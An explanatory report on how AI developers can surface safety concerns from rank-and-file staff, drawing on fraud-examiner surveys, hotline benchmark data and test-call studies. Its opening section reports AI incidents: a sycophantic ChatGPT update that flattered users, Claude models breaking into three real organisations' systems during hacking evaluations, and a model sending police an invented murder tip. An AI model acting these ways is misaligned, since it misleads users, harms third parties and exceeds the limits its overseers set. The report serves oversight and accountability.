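# Surfacing Safety Knowledge Held by Rank-and-File Staff at AI Developers

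## Why safety knowledge is spread across a developer's staff, and what a reporting channel does

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Rank-and-file staff hold much of what such a company could know about the dangers of its models. These are employees and contractors without executive authority, including well-known researchers who cannot stop a release. A reporting channel is a route for taking their concerns to someone able to act on them. An internal channel leads to a recipient within the company or working for it, such as a manager, the board or a contractor-run hotline. An external channel leads to an outside recipient, such as a regulator, an independent body or a journalist. A tip is a report that alerts its recipient to a possible problem.

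Before OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025, its evaluations and user trials looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured. OpenAI wrote that May that it had weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and decided to launch. It later withdrew the update and admitted that launching it had been "the wrong call".

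An inadequate check contributed to three incidents at Anthropic. The company tests its models' hacking skills in simulated networks, some of which an outside firm, Irregular, built. These networks should have had no connection to the internet, but some did because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that careful validation of the connections beforehand would have helped to expose the fault sooner.

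Nobody had read the records of these incidents closely enough. The earliest of the first three dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and had found all three by the next day. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In a separate test that July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, and the police complained that the company took two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

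OpenAI's testers spoke up but lost the argument. In the Anthropic break-ins, by the company's account, neither Anthropic nor its partner knew of the open connection, so no one had anything to report yet. In both cases, the people best placed to spot the problem were those who ran the tests or built the environments, several levels below anyone who decides on a release.

### Why managers may not hear

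The most obvious reason safety knowledge is spread across a developer's staff is specialisation. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often the only people with the information and expertise to identify a model's risks will be those who helped create it. A developer can appoint a central team to collect this knowledge, but then the people who write the assessments are not those closest to the models, and the team can end up filing warnings without acting on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives these problems as the best case for OpenAI's decision in 2026 to move its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The move brings assessors closer to the staff who notice risks, but it may also put those assessors under a manager with a product to ship.

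Developers also deliberately divide knowledge to protect it from theft. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a practice at OpenAI called "tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that these restrictions separate even senior staff from one another. Gizmodo reported a former OpenAI engineer's account of separate workspaces with layered permissions in the company's chat system. Under such rules, someone who sees an odd result may have no way to learn whether another team has seen it too, and may be unsure whom they are allowed to ask.

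Managers also filter out concerns as they pass news upward. Each has to shorten what they heard, and a vague worry is easier to drop than a test score. If a concern must go through three managers and each passes on 80% of the concerns they receive, about half reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), even if everyone acts in good faith.

Deadlines make each of these losses more likely, and they can keep executives from acting on the warnings they do receive. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security around the company's models, and the executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

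### Three kinds of concern

What a person can expect from a channel depends a good deal on which rule, if any, the problem breaks.

An employee who learns that the company has broken the law, for example by lying to a regulator, can point to an offence and to an authority with the power to punish it. The law may also forbid retaliation for reporting, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. Such laws protect only the workers they define as covered employees, and the definition may exclude contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that including contractors could strengthen accountability, but that developers might then have to build additional reporting channels.

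**A breach of the company's own safety framework.** A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for managing severe risks from its models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A team that skips an evaluation the framework requires has broken a company promise, but not necessarily a law. Some companies have internal channels for reporting such breaches. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets any employee raise a potential violation. The policy Anthropic published in December 2025 covered suspected breaches of its framework and left other misconduct to policies it had not yet made public, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry.

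A dangerous decision at an AI company may not be illegal. In a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold, a company learns from a routine internal evaluation that its new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity".

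Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, explain why the law should not protect reports of dangerous but lawful conduct only when the conduct breaches company policy. A company with few and weak policies would then face few protected reports, so each company would have a reason to promise less. Statutes that cover dangers even when no law is broken avoid this perverse incentive by testing how serious and likely the danger is. That test is harder to apply than a written rule, and the reporter has to guess whether a court would find the danger substantial enough.

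### Disagreement, internal reports and whistleblowing

Most safety worries at a developer begin as ordinary disagreement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes staff who thought some models were too dangerous to release. Arguing that view in a meeting is part of an engineer's job. The argument becomes an internal report when the engineer takes a specific problem to someone who is responsible for dealing with it and must respond.

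Whistleblowing is harder to define. Near and Miceli's 1985 definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, covers any current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to anyone who may be able to act. A report to the company's own hotline would count. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* has a narrower definition, in which the recipient, inside or outside the organisation, must be someone the reporter is not authorised to contact. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing channels because it separates authorised internal reports from disclosures that bypass authorised channels. Statutes use other definitions, and some protect internal reports as whistleblowing.

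One concern can pass through all these forms. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that, in its writer's experience as a journalist, people usually raise a matter informally more than once, and nearly all then try an official channel without success before they approach the press or legislators. The article also accepts as fair executives' worry that generous rules could make a company unmanageable or protect staff who leak trade secrets. A channel that settles concerns early helps both staff and executives.

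### From noticing to answering

A concern has to pass six steps before the channel has done its work.

| Step | What happens | How the concern gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Somebody sees a fault and recognises it as one | Nobody reads the log, or no test exists for the fault |
| Reported | That person tells someone with a duty to deal with it | Fear of retaliation; doubt that it would help; belief that a colleague has already spoken |
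| Triaged | The recipient sorts reports and decides which to pursue, who takes them and how fast | Too many reports, or too little expertise to judge them |
| Investigated | Somebody with access checks the facts | The investigator cannot get into the project, or works for the person concerned |
| Acted on | Somebody with authority fixes the problem, delays the release or openly accepts the risk | A release date wins, or nobody knows whose decision it is |
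| Answered | The reporter learns the outcome and the reasons | Silence, after which the reporter gives up or goes outside |

Companies and lawmakers focus mostly on reporting, and on retaliation in particular, but the steps after a report is made can fail just as badly. Bullock and Arnold warned California that, by default, government would have no clear chain of command for processing a disclosure and getting it to decision-makers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a developer take their findings first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the matter is grave or unresolved, and to a government body in exceptional cases.

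A little arithmetic links the steps. Let *k* be the number of people who have noticed a problem, *r* the chance that any one of them reports it, and *t* the chance that triage passes a given report on. One person's knowledge gets through with probability *rt* and fails to get through with probability 1 − *rt*. If the people act independently, and triage judges each report afresh, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *rt*)^*k*. The chance that the problem gets through at least once is therefore

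1 − (1 − *rt*)^*k*

If five people can see a problem, each has a 20% chance of reporting it, and a triage desk passes on half of what it receives, then *rt* is 0.1 and the chance that at least one report gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Doubling the chance of reporting to 40% raises this to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Because *r* and *t* enter only as a product, a triage desk that passed on every true report would achieve the same gain without anyone becoming more willing to report. Secrecy between teams lowers *k*, the number of people who can see the problem. If only two of the five can see it, the original 41% falls to 19%.

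The independence assumption is optimistic, and it can fail either when staff decide whether to report or when the desk triages their reports. A reviewer who misjudges the first report will probably misjudge the next four for the same reason. If the desk in effect makes a single decision about the problem, however many reports come in, the chance is *t* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*), which is 34% with the original numbers and can never exceed 50%. Several reports might also strengthen each other if the reviewer notices that they agree.

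Each witness may assume that another has already reported the problem. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a survey and two experiments. The survey covered 132 employees of a large electronics company and their managers, and the experiments involved 163 students and 440 working adults, according to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). The more widely colleagues knew of an issue, the less willing each of them was to raise it with management, even after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe to speak and thought it would do any good. The survey can show only a correlation, and the experiment with working adults used an imagined scenario, so the size of the effect inside an AI developer is unknown. Its direction still matters for the formula, because *r* then shrinks as *k* grows. If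 a lone witness would report with a chance of 50% but each of five would do so with a chance of only 10%, the problem gets through a triage desk with *t* = 0.5 25% of the time with one witness and 23% of the time with five.

### Missing true reports and pursuing false ones

A reporting channel can err by dropping a true report or by pursuing a false one. Dropping a true report leaves the hazard in place and teaches the reporter that speaking up is useless. Pursuing a false one takes up investigators' time, may delay a release needlessly and can harm an innocent colleague. Unless the people who triage reports become more skilled, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

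Anthropic has had both problems with its own automated alerts, dismissing some that were correct and reviewing many that revealed nothing serious and new. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn. In some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use. The company was also producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins to about 481 million transcripts, the first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. That review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Human reports are far fewer, but each takes hours of someone's time, whereas software can read millions of transcripts.

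How likely a report must be to deserve investigation depends on how much harm it could avert. In the simplest case, a report is worth investigating when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that it is true, *L* is the harm that acting on it would avert and *c* is the cost of investigating. If a check costs $10,000 and could avert $10 million of damage, it is justified when the chance that the report is true is more than one in a thousand. When the hazard is severe, even quite doubtful reports are therefore worth pursuing, until there are so many that they delay the investigation of true ones.

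The usual statistics on channels measure only part of this. Yield is the share of reports that lead to a finding or an action. The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that investigators judge to be at least partly correct. Suppose that 10 of 100 reports are true and that investigators judge correctly every report they receive. A triage desk that passes on 5 true and 9 false reports has a substantiation rate of 36% and misses half of the true reports. A stricter desk that passes on 2 true reports and 1 false one has a rate of 67% but misses 8 of the 10 true reports. A high rate may therefore mean that staff report carefully or that the desk rejects nearly every report.

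### Evidence from other fields

AI developers have published very little that could be used to estimate *r* or *t*. In December 2025, by AIWI's count, four of the six major companies had not published even their whistleblowing policies, and no AI company had published reports on how staff used its channel and what came of it. Fraud examiners, securities regulators and the aviation and nuclear industries have kept records for much longer, and insiders in those fields are in a similar position: they see something early, weigh the risks of speaking and then depend on someone else to judge the report. None of these records include problems that nobody ever discovered. The analogy is weakest in how hazards are identified. A fraud investigator can check a ledger against a statute, and an aviation analyst can compare a near miss with many others on similar aircraft, but a researcher who suspects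 that a model is concealing what it can do may have no offence to cite, no accepted test to run and no earlier case for comparison. Figures from fraud are therefore a better guide to whether people will report a breach of law than to whether the staff who triage reports will recognise a danger that no rule yet describes.

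## Surveys of fraud examiners: how often insiders detect misconduct

Since 1996, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has studied how frauds come to light. Tips have been the most common way frauds are detected in every edition of its Report to the Nations. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. All are occupational frauds, in which people enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources or assets. Typical examples are false invoices, stolen stock and bribes from suppliers.

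ACFE collects its cases from investigators rather than companies. Only certified examiners could answer its *2025 Global Fraud Survey* (2025), which supplied the cases for the 2026 edition. Each described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who the culprit was. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them. Some 59% of the participants investigated fraud for their own employer, 22% worked for professional services firms and 17% for law enforcement agencies. Because examiners reported only their largest case, however many they had investigated, the sample leans towards big frauds.

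### How the frauds came to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees. These shares have barely changed since ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), but a larger share of formal reports now comes through web forms and a smaller share through telephone hotlines.

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
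|---|---|---|
| **Share of all frauds** | | |
| Detected by a tip | 43% | 43% |
| Detected by internal audit | 14% | 15% |
| Detected by management review | 13% | 13% |
| **Share of tips** | | |
| From employees | 52% | 55% |
| From customers | 21% | 21% |
| From vendors | 11% | 11% |
| Anonymous | 15% | 14% |
| **Share of tips sent through a formal channel** | | |
| By web form | 40% | 46% |
| By email | 37% | 34% |
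| By telephone | 30% | 23% |
| **Share of tips made informally** | | |
| To a direct supervisor first | 29% | 32% |

ACFE does not publish the share of all cases that began with an employee's tip, but multiplying the share of cases detected by tips (43%) by the share of those tips that came from employees (55%) gives an estimate of about 24%. The same calculation for 2024 gives 22%.

The true share could be somewhat higher or lower. Examiners could name more than one source for a tip, so the source percentages add up to more than 100%. Some anonymous tipsters were presumably employees. If all of them were, and examiners had counted none of them as employees, the share would rise to 30%. The 2026 edition also contains an unexplained discrepancy. Its table of losses by detection method lists 341 tips among 1,044 cases, or only 33%, which would put employees' tips at 18% of cases. The matching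 table for 2024 agrees with the headline figure.

Tips were the most common way to find a fraud but not the quickest. Frauds exposed by tips had run for a median of 12 months, the same as in the whole sample. Automated transaction monitoring caught frauds after a median of 7 months and surveillance after 6, although each accounted for only a few percent of cases.

In the 2024 edition, 53% of tips arrived through a formal channel, such as a hotline or web form. The rest went informally to supervisors, executives, coworkers, auditors, lawyers and others, and direct supervisors were the most common first choice. ACFE recommends training all staff in what to do when someone tells them of a suspected fraud, because any of them may be the first to hear of one.

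Despite the 55% figure, the survey does not show how much fraud rank-and-file staff detect. ACFE sorts culprits into employees, managers, and owners or executives, but it does not sort tipsters by seniority. Its figures on tips use "employee" for people inside the organisation, as opposed to customers, vendors and other outsiders, so a finance director who reports the chief executive counts as an employee, just as a warehouse clerk does. Contractors have no category of their own.

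### Hotlines and training

Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 at those without one, and their frauds lasted a median of 12 months instead of 17. In 2024 ACFE also found that organisations with hotlines were nearly twice as likely to detect a fraud through a tip.

These comparisons do not establish that the hotlines caused the difference. Some 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also far more likely to have a fraud department, surprise audits and data monitoring. All 18 of the controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower median losses. An external audit of the accounts was associated with the same one-third reduction as a hotline, although external auditors exposed no more than 3% of the frauds. Employee support programmes were associated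 with a slightly larger reduction, 36%. A support programme seems unlikely to uncover false invoices, so much of the pattern probably reflects the kind of organisation that adopts such controls. A hotline could also lower the median loss by revealing small frauds that would otherwise go unnoticed, without making any large fraud smaller.

The claim about training is weaker still. ACFE states that employees whose organisations offered fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. It bases this on the finding that 71% of employees who sent tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of victim organisations trained their employees, so most tipsters would have had training even if it made no difference. After allowing for this, employees' tips exposed about 25% of frauds at organisations with training (0.24 × 0.71 / 0.67) and 21% at those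 without (0.24 × 0.29 / 0.33). The ratio is about 1.2, and organisation size could account for some of the difference.

### Cases that never enter the sample

The survey covers only cases that somebody detected, investigated and solved. ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) acknowledges that some frauds stay hidden and that organisations do not formally report every fraud they find. The sample also depends on who hires certified examiners and which examiners volunteer.

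This selection bias matters most for failed tips. If a supervisor ignored a warning or an investigator wrongly dismissed it, no completed case followed, so the survey omits the tip. Researchers therefore cannot use ACFE's data to estimate how likely a witness is to report a problem or how likely triage is to pass the report on. Hotline operators and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, do keep records of failed tips.

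The 24% figure is a share of detected frauds, so it also doesn't measure how willing employees are to speak. It falls when auditors get better at finding fraud and rises when a company cuts its audit budget, even if employees behave the same way.

### A sample from public records

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found a smaller role for employees at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 class actions, lawsuits that shareholders bring jointly when they believe a company has misled them. They kept domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed several types of suit, including those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. The companies settled before any verdict, so no court decided whether they had meant to deceive.

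For each case, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles to identify who first prompted the exposure. Management or the board did so in 64 of the 216 cases. Employees did so in 26 cases, which is 12% of the total and 17% of the 152 not exposed by management or the board. They were still the largest single group of detectors outside management and the board, ahead of short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) at 14.5%, auditors at 10.5% and the SEC at 7%.

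The share is lower than ACFE's partly because the frauds are different. In ACFE's cases the employer is the victim, so an honest manager has good reason to welcome a tip. The shareholders' suits accused the company itself of misleading investors, so an employee who went to a superior might have been talking to someone involved.

The lawsuits also leave out frauds that companies settled quietly. If an employee warns a manager and the company fixes the problem before the public hears of it, the share price doesn't fall and no one files a class action. ACFE's examiners can report such cases. Of the organisations in its survey that did not refer their fraud to the police, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

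Dyck and colleagues also assigned credit strictly. They attributed the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already emerging when she came forward. They concede that employees may have secretly tipped off journalists or analysts in some cases, which would make their figure for employees too low.

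Selection also complicates Dyck and colleagues' finding on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This 2002 law required audit committees of listed companies to set up a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, and it strengthened protection against dismissal. After it passed, the share of externally exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18% (21 of 114) to 13% (5 of 38). Dyck and colleagues infer that the protections did not make employees more willing to come forward. With only five cases after the law, the fall could easily be chance. The auditors' share also rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which lowers the combined share of all other groups. Better internal channels could even have contributed to the fall, since a complaint that an audit committee resolves early never becomes a public scandal.

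### Who the employees were

ACFE's figures don't show employees' seniority, but Dyck and colleagues give some idea of it by listing the employees in their 26 cases. They include two engineers, a management trainee, a project manager and a group of unionised maintenance workers. But in nine of the cases the source was an executive, a vice president or a chief officer, and one was a newly appointed chief executive. At least a third of the cases the study counts as employee whistleblowing therefore came from people who were not rank-and-file staff.

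In 82% of the cases where the employee who spoke up was named, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost significant responsibilities. The employee stayed unnamed in more than a third of the 26 cases. Dyck and colleagues suspect that employees who kept quiet faced even worse prospects if they spoke up, since those who did speak had chosen to despite the risks.

Money may have persuaded some of them. Under the False Claims Act, a US law on fraud against the government, a person who brings relevant information can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the externally detected frauds in healthcare (7 of 17) and 14% in other industries. The healthcare sample is small, but the difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation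 and for the industry's typical number of management layers. They also checked whether rewards attracted baseless claims. Courts dismissed, or companies settled for small sums, a smaller share of shareholder suits in healthcare (13 of 30) than in other industries (272 of 471). This suggests that rewards did not lead to more weak lawsuits, but it does not measure how many poor tips reached the government.

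### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud is missing from samples like their own (*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, 2023). About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the scandal, they all had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers began looking at them with suspicion. This made any fraud the companies had already begun much more likely to surface.

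The calculation needs only a few symbols. Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud before the collapse, *d* the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times and *s* the chance that it does so under the extra scrutiny. Investigators then find fraud at a share *fd* of ordinary companies and *fs* of former Andersen clients. Dividing the first by the second gives

*fd* / *fs* = *d* / *s*

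The unknown *f* cancels out. Because *s* cannot be greater than 1, the ratio is at least *d*, so it is an upper limit on the normal chance of detection. For example, if fraud surfaced at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, at most a third of frauds would come to light in normal times.

The best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%, which would mean that at least two thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. The result depends on the definition of fraud: the ratio was 29% for frauds that auditors had exposed but 52% for those that led to a particular type of SEC enforcement action. It also depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, *f* would not cancel out and the method would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud. Dyck and colleagues support the assumption by citing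 earlier research in which Andersen's clients were no more likely than similar companies to have to correct their accounts.

ACFE's 24% figure reveals little about how often employees notice fraud and stay silent, because it covers only detected frauds. Suppose that 333 of 1,000 frauds are detected, 80 of them through employees' tips. Those tips account for 24% of detected frauds whether employees noticed 100 of the 1,000 frauds and exposed 80% of them, or noticed 800 and exposed 10%.

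### What carries over to AI developers

Most AI safety problems would not qualify as cases for the ACFE. For example, OpenAI released a sycophantic model despite its testers' doubts, and test networks at Anthropic had an unnoticed connection to the internet. Neither problem involved theft from the company, a culprit to identify, or a loss in the company's accounts.

Fraud investigators can use those accounts to find frauds that no employee reports. Internal audit and account reconciliation together exposed about 20% of ACFE's cases. The accounts also help investigators determine whether a tip was right and how much was at stake. An AI developer's closest equivalent is its records of tests and model behaviour, but someone has to know what to look for in them, and a researcher who fears that a model is hiding an ability may find no entry that proves or disproves it. So neither ACFE's 24% nor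 the 17% from the shareholder suits is a sound estimate of how many AI hazards employees will reveal.

The explanation for why employees expose fraud applies to AI developers better than the numbers do. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees come across the evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. In their data, a detector with inside information was 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposed a fraud, although the effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero when they gave more weight to the costliest cases. Insiders should have a greater advantage at an AI developer before a model's release, because customers, vendors, journalists and investors can see little of an unreleased model. Customers and vendors sent almost a third of ACFE's tips.

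ACFE's figures also suggest that concerns about senior people may take longer to surface. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Executives can hide their actions better, and their subordinates may be more afraid to report them, but the survey does not separate these explanations. Executives at an AI developer decide whether to release a model, so a safety concern will often be about their judgment, even when nobody has been dishonest.

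Some safety concerns become fraud cases. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, ran into misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards, and Dyck and colleagues credit him with exposing a fraud on the company's shareholders. His colleagues shunned him, and he later said he wouldn't do it again. An engineer at an AI developer would have a comparable case only if the company had misled its investors about the danger.

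## Company hotline records and test calls

Unlike ACFE's sample, hotline records include reports that investigators rejected or could not resolve. Few companies publish these records, but the contractors that run their hotlines can pool them. The largest collection belongs to NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management software. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations, which together have 77 million employees. To keep a few very large clients from dominating the results, NAVEX calculates most figures for each organisation and then takes the median.

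| | Median organisation | Middle 80% of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.3 to 13.6 |
| Share of reports made anonymously | 55% | 12 to 84% |
| Anonymous reports to which the reporter later returned | 31% | 9 to 53% |
| Substantiation rate | 44% | 8 to 83% |
| Days from report to closure | 28 | 9 to 88 |

Some of the spread in reporting rates comes from differences in how organisations count reports. Those that track only their web form and telephone line had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, compared with 2.36 at those that also log concerns from conversations, emails and letters.

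Organisations closed 15 to 25% of reports within a day, depending on the subject, but NAVEX warns that many of these cases have moved to another department, which is still investigating. Organisations took no action on 14% of substantiated reports overall, but on 22% of those about the environment, health and safety. Among organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, the figure was 36%.

Most of these reports have little to do with the hazards that concern an AI developer. Nearly half were about workplace conduct, such as bullying or discrimination. The category closest to concerns about a dangerous model is probably product quality and safety, which made up 0.69% of reports. A developer with 5,000 employees and typical reporting rates would receive about 83 reports a year, and only about one every two years would concern product quality or safety. Its board could therefore hardly tell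 from the number of reports alone whether researchers were raising their worries.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

A busy hotline may mean that a company has many problems or that its staff are willing to report them. Suppose employees at one company notice 100 problems and report 10% of them, while employees at another notice 40 and report half. The second company receives 20 reports and the first only 10, although employees at the first noticed more than twice as many problems.

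Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting professors, used NAVEX's records to study what hotline activity indicates. Their *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* appeared in a journal in 2020, after they summarised a draft in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They examined the systems of more than 900 listed companies, which held nearly two million reports according to Pelletier's *Whistleblower Hotlines* (2019). They did not see names or the text of the reports. Their three measures of use included the number of reports and how much information reporters provided, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

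In the 2018 draft, companies that used their hotlines more had fewer material lawsuits, meaning those large enough to matter to investors. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that used its hotline more than five in six others did, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% (about two lawsuits in 30) and 20.4%. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the published version also links greater use to fewer and smaller government fines. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with greater hotline use had more reports made to regulators, which some executives might fear.

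These results are evidence against treating every report as a bad sign. If the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of misconduct, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch think the reports let managers deal with problems before anyone sues.

As with ACFE's hotline figures, the pattern may reflect good management rather than any effect of the hotlines. Companies that used their hotlines more were older and more profitable, while those with weaker corporate governance used them less. So did companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings management, the practice of adjusting accounting estimates to make profits look better. Stubben and Welch acknowledge that this last result could arise because such companies don't promote their hotlines or because active hotlines deter the practice. A better test of cause would be to promote a hotline at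 randomly chosen offices and compare them with the rest.

NAVEX has a commercial interest in the claim that internal reporting itself reduces fines. Its marketing paper *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation* says that more reporting "can lower fines by as much as $8 million".

In an article on NAVEX's website, Stubben and Welch write that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero hotline reports. This is a poor goal because a company can meet it by not telling staff about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it. The article cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

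The benchmark understates this problem because it omits organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. Among the remaining organisations with the lowest reporting levels, an unusually large share of reports concern accounting and an unusually small share concern workplace conduct. NAVEX suspects that these organisations may not have explained what the hotline is for. Researchers at an AI developer could similarly fail to realise that they can report safety concerns if the company advertised its channel as a place to report fraud and harassment.

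### Named and anonymous reports

At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Safecall (2026), another hotline company, found that 56% of reports were anonymous, almost the same share as NAVEX found, so most reports are of the kind that is less often substantiated.

The gap in substantiation need not mean that anonymous reporters are less honest. They tend to use different routes, and NAVEX's substantiation rates vary widely by route:

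| Route | Reports made anonymously | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| In person, by email or by other means | 3% | 60% |

Web reports are anonymous more often than telephone reports, yet investigators substantiate more of them. The high substantiation rate for the remaining routes may partly reflect what managers choose to log, because a manager who hears a vague complaint may record it only once it looks serious.

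NAVEX's method could also understate the gap. Its substantiation rate leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports seem more likely to be closed for that reason. Suppose investigators reach a conclusion on 100 anonymous reports, substantiating 34 of them, and close another 50 for lack of information. The published rate would be 34%, but investigators would have substantiated only 23% of all 150 reports.

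Even so, a company that refused anonymous reports could miss valid ones. If a company matched the medians and received 100 reports on which investigators could reach a conclusion, its 55 anonymous reports would yield about 19 substantiated cases and its 45 named reports about 23. Without anonymity, the company would lose some of those 19 cases. The number would depend on how many reporters were willing to give their names, which can't be determined from the records.

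### Sending test reports to 250 companies

Hotline records omit people who tried to report and failed. To find out how often that might happen, Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, sent invented concerns to the hotlines of nearly 250 American companies (*Paper Versus Practice*, 2020). He had drawn 250 companies at random from the 685 in two stock indices of large and medium-sized firms. His working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the method in detail.

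He wrote four scripts, each ending with a question, and spread them over two months:

- A city councillor wants to use the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school. The council makes zoning decisions that affect the company. May the company agree?
- A supervisor wants to hold back payment of some invoices to balance the budget between quarters. Should the employee go along with it?
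- A colleague appears in a photograph of a white-supremacist rally, holding a sign with a swastika. Does that violate company policy?
- An employee who does not drink for religious reasons fears losing work to colleagues who drink with clients. What should the employee do?

Soltes wrote like an insider but avoided saying he was an employee. If a form required an answer, he left it on "employee" and added that he did not want to give his position. He submitted the concerns by web form or, if that wasn't possible, by email. In an earlier telephone trial, operators had differed so much in how well they recorded his words that companies would have received different reports. This inconsistency may be one reason telephone reports have the lowest substantiation rate in NAVEX's data. Outside contractors answered about 90% of the telephone hotlines he called. Their operators might not understand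 a technical concern about a model, so the problem would matter even more for such reports.

Of the 231 companies whose hotlines Soltes could test, 49 (21%) had at least one obstacle. Most of the obstacles were on websites. Twenty links led only to a contractor's general page, and 13 forms were unusable, for instance because they required a location but did not list the right one. Messages to four email addresses bounced, and two telephone numbers were dead. One "anonymous" mailbox accepted messages only from the company's own email accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the hotline told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

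Soltes suggests that many of these hotlines once worked and then stopped working properly without anyone noticing. A company can check for such faults cheaply by making test calls, as he did. His figure probably understates how common the faults are across all companies, since the large firms he tested are more likely to have dedicated compliance staff.

Of the 638 concerns that got through, companies failed to answer 64 (10%) within two weeks and answered the rest in less than five days on average. Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate when they dismiss hotlines as legal cover with no follow-up.

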